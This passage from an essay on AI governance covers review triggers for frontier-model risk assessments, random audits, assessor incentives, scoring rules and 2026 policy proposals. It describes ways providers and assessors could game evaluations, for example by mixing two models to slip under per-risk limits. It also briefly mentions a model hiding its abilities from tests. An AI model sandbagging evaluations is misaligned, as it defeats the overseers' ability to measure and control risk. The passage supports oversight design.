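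I would use only two of the five signals, threshold-crossing and major novelty, as triggers, and treat the other three as reasons to widen the range before checking whether it crosses the threshold. If any of the five could trigger a review, and each gave a false alarm for 20% of harmless systems, independently of the others, 67% of harmless systems would be reviewed (1 − 0.8⁵).

Setting a separate limit for each type of risk creates another loophole. Suppose a regulator reviews any service that gives harmful help in more than 6% of biology tests or more than 6% of hacking tests. One model fails 10% of the biology tests and none of the hacking tests, while a second fails none of the biology tests and 10% of the hacking tests. Either model alone would trigger a review. But a service that sends each request to one of the two at random fails 5% of each kind of test and avoids a review, even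 though neither model has improved.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. A regulator can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant results also counts as non-compliant. A limit of 8% on the sum of the two failure rates would meet this condition, since both models and the mixture have a sum of 10%. But a service could then fail 7% of biology tests if it did well enough on hacking. The theorem covers only behaviour that tests can observe, so it offers no protection against a model that hides its abilities.

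### What random audits add

Imagine 100 assessments, 10 of which concern dangerous systems. Experts mark 30 assessments as low confidence, and these include 4 of the 10. Reviewing all 30 finds at most 4 dangerous systems. The other 6 are among the 70 assessments the experts felt sure about. Auditing a random tenth of those 70 finds 0.6 more on average.

An institution with enough reviewers would do both, but one that can carry out only ten reviews has to choose. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers always recognize a dangerous system.

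| Triggered reviews | Random audits of confident ratings | Dangerous systems found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.86 |

Triggered reviews find more dangerous systems than random audits do, so they should get most of the budget. But using two of the ten reviews for random audits lowers the expected number of dangerous systems found by only about 0.1, and those audits are the institution's only way to see what the trigger misses.

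That view matters most once people game the trigger. Suppose assessors learn to hide half their doubts and mark only 15 assessments as low confidence, 2 of which concern dangerous systems. Triggered reviews would still find a dangerous system in 2 of every 15 cases, the same rate as before. The institution's records would look normal even though the trigger would now miss 8 dangerous systems instead of 6.

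Random audits reveal this slowly. In the original example, a batch of seven audits finds nothing 52% of the time, even though the trigger has missed most of the dangerous systems. After five batches, the chance of finding nothing drops to about 4%. An institution should therefore pool its audit results over several rounds, or with other institutions, before it decides that the confident ratings are sound. It can audit high-stakes systems more often, as long as every system has some chance of selection and nobody can predict which ones will be selected.

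Audits can also discourage exaggeration. If avoiding a review is worth 5 units to a developer and auditors check one confident rating in ten, the penalty for a false rating must exceed 50 units, or 100 if auditors recognize only half of the false ratings they check. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. With a one in ten chance of detection, the maximum fine would deter only violations worth less than $100,000 a day. The penalty should apply to hidden evidence or a long record of exaggeration. If it applied to every honest mistake, assessors would mark everything as doubtful and give reviewers more cases than they could handle.

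The best-known field experiment on audits supports the idea, but it tested much heavier auditing. The economist Benjamin Olken reported in 2007 that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending on Indonesian village roads by about eight percentage points. The experiment doesn't show how much a 10% chance would achieve.

### Too few reviewers

Suppose 30 assessments trigger a review every quarter and reviewers can handle ten. After a year, 80 are waiting. If each one delays a release, the institution will face strong pressure to loosen the trigger. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms have a similar effect because they damage a warning system's credibility.

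In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said that a proposed federal framework relied on things that did not yet exist, including evaluation methods and a body of certified assessors. It expected them to take several years to build. The White House has nevertheless given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

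Existing reviewers also can't see everything. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A random audit today is therefore better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate concealment. A trigger should require a depth of review that auditors can deliver, and reserve the deepest reviews for the decisions with the most at stake.

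### Who gains from doubt

Under a review trigger, expressing doubt causes delay, so assessors gain by sounding sure. Their clients may encourage this even without a trigger. In experiments published in 2011, Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore found that people choosing advisers favoured confident ones, and that competition for clients made advisers more overconfident.

The danger grows if developers can choose their own evaluators. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress for letting evaluators certify themselves. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

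An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a trial reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The trial changed several rules at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections for AI, including standard contracts to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers.

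When doubt has no consequence, as under separate reporting, developers gain by not testing their models. A test might reveal a danger they would have to deal with, while skipping it only adds a line about limited evidence to a report. Psychologists call this strategic or wilful ignorance. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. They could click a button, for free, to learn whether taking the $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5. Of those offered the button, 44% didn't click it. A 2023 review by Linh Vu and colleagues, which combined many such experiments, found that 40% of participants avoided the information.

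Unlike people in a laboratory, an AI developer has commercial reasons to learn what its models can do, but it has less reason to run a test that could only delay a launch. A review trigger can correct this if it treats a missing test as low confidence, so that skipping the test starts a review.

When doubt leads to strict safeguards, as under a raised rating, a developer's opponents gain by manufacturing it. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson used doubt for the opposite purpose, to hold off regulation, and wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Doubt about the harm from smoking protected the company because governments had to show that cigarettes were dangerous. If developers had to show that a model was safe, doubt would instead help a rival or a campaign group that wanted to stop it.

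Whichever side bears the burden of proof, an institution can ask anyone who raises a doubt what evidence would settle it and which decision that evidence might change. A critic who has found a real gap in a test can usually answer, while someone who only wants delay will find it harder, particularly if the institution has already set a deadline.

### Paying for honest answers

A proper scoring rule rewards experts for reporting what they actually believe. The Brier score, which Friedman used for security officials, is one example. If an expert believes a claim has probability p of being true but reports q, the expected penalty is

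p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The expert can't change the first term on the right. The second is smallest when q equals p, so the expert gets the best expected score by reporting honestly.

But a small exaggeration adds very little to the penalty. Suppose a review starts whenever an expert is less than 80% sure that a model can't help a novice make a weapon. An expert who is 75% sure can report 80%, which adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty and avoids the review. The institution could reduce this temptation by replacing the cutoff with a chance of review that falls steadily from 100% when the expert is 50% sure to 10% when the expert is certain. Moving from 75% to 80% would then lower the chance of review only from 55% to 46%. The 10% minimum also works as a random audit.

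Scoring rules fail for events that never resolve. If a developer restricts a model because experts fear a catastrophe, nobody learns what would have happened without the restrictions. Scoring rules also work poorly for rare events that do resolve. An expert who believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% will get a better score than a colleague who honestly reports 1% 99 times out of 100. On average, the understatement adds 0.000081 to the Brier penalty, which is trivial compared with the value of a launch.

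A partial solution is to score assessors on predictions that can be checked soon. Before the institution draws its random audits, each assessor could predict what an audit of the system would find. The selection must be random because if the institution scored only triggered reviews, assessors could avoid being scored by sounding confident. For questions that no audit can answer, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed "reciprocal scoring" in 2021, which rewards each of two groups for predicting the other's median forecast. Both methods reward agreement with other people's judgment, so neither can expose a mistake that everyone shares.

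### Evidence and understanding as inputs

Several proposals from 2026 would make the quality of the evidence part of the decision. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, would allow an organization to take a decision D only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where Conf(D | E) is its confidence that the evidence E justifies the decision, and τ(D) is a bar set in advance that rises with the stakes. Below the bar, the organization gathers more evidence, defers the decision or adds controls.

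They illustrate this with two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both see 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomized trial and records when doctors overrule it. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure. Hospital A can justify continuing to use the model and Hospital B can't, although nothing suggests that B's patients are in more danger.

The rule is less clear about what happens while a decision is deferred. Deferring a decision to deploy a new model keeps it off the market, but deferring a decision to pause a model already in use leaves it running. Unless the rule sets a default, the same lack of evidence therefore leads to caution in the first case and continued exposure to risk in the second.

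Srivastava and Sah also want evidence to expire. In their simplest illustration, confidence in a decision falls exponentially. If it started at 95% and halved every 12 months, it would fall below an 80% threshold after about three months. They stress that real evidence often becomes outdated suddenly, for instance when a rival system appears. They concede that their framework is untested and doesn't deal with people who manipulate evidence, which they call "a serious gap".

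Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, focus on the decision-maker, who keeps a register of everything they don't fully grasp and notes whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must resolve the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide. A feeling of unease also formally triggers a search for causes, such as an unexamined assumption or an awkward fact that someone has played down. If the unease remains after the search, it becomes an objection to the safety argument.

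Like the threshold signal, the register ignores gaps that can't affect the decision, but it can also be gamed, because a manager who wants to approve a system can keep the list short. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests meant to prevent this, but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers. For example, the manager might have to defend the safety argument without an AI assistant, or respond to a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI system.

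Mengesha would instead rely on financial incentives. AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, stating what they would do if certain events occurred. Each could also post a bond, which it would lose if it didn't act when its own trigger was met. A regulator could then enforce the promise without proving that the system was dangerous. A developer could still write a trigger that is unlikely ever to be met, so Mengesha wants an independent panel to choose the scenarios and set the standards for auditing the plans. Companies may still resist making specific commitments, because vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators.

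### Writing the rule

A usable rule has to settle six things before anyone knows the result. For Model B, it might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Signal | The range for the probability of harm includes 5% after adjustment for the assessors' record, or a required test is missing |
| Review | Two outside teams use different methods to test whether the model can guide a novice through the disputed laboratory step |
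| Interim safeguards | Only vetted users get access, and the developer doesn't publish the weights |
| Deadline | Five weeks after both teams receive full access |
| Who decides | A committee that doesn't report to the people launching the model |
| End of the review | The committee acts on the average estimate, publishes the remaining doubt and names the evidence that would reopen the case |

The deadline runs from the day reviewers get full access because a developer could otherwise use up the time by answering slowly. If the model is automatically cleared at the deadline, the developer gains by stalling, and if it is automatically restricted, its opponents gain by stalling. The rule can instead disadvantage whoever caused the delay. The interim safeguards stay if the developer withheld information, but if the reviewers had everything they needed and ran late, the committee decides on the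 evidence it has.

The committee should also be separate from the people who produce the evidence and those who check it, as Srivastava and Sah recommend. Of the three bills before Congress, only the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave testing to independent organizations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so developers would need their own rules in the meantime.

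Some reviews will end without an answer. If Model B's average estimate is still 1%, below the 5% threshold, the committee lifts the interim safeguards even though the range remains wide. It keeps them for Model C, whose average is 5.5%. The committee orders another review only if someone can name a test that might change the decision and would be worth running. Otherwise the same doubt could trigger one review after another.

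The committee can also make a smaller decision. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found serious objections they couldn't answer, so they changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and evidence. For Model B, the committee might leave the weights unpublished and approve access through the developer's servers, since the developer can withdraw that access.

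Even a clear result should have an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Model B's clearance, for instance, should end if the developer connects the model to laboratory equipment.
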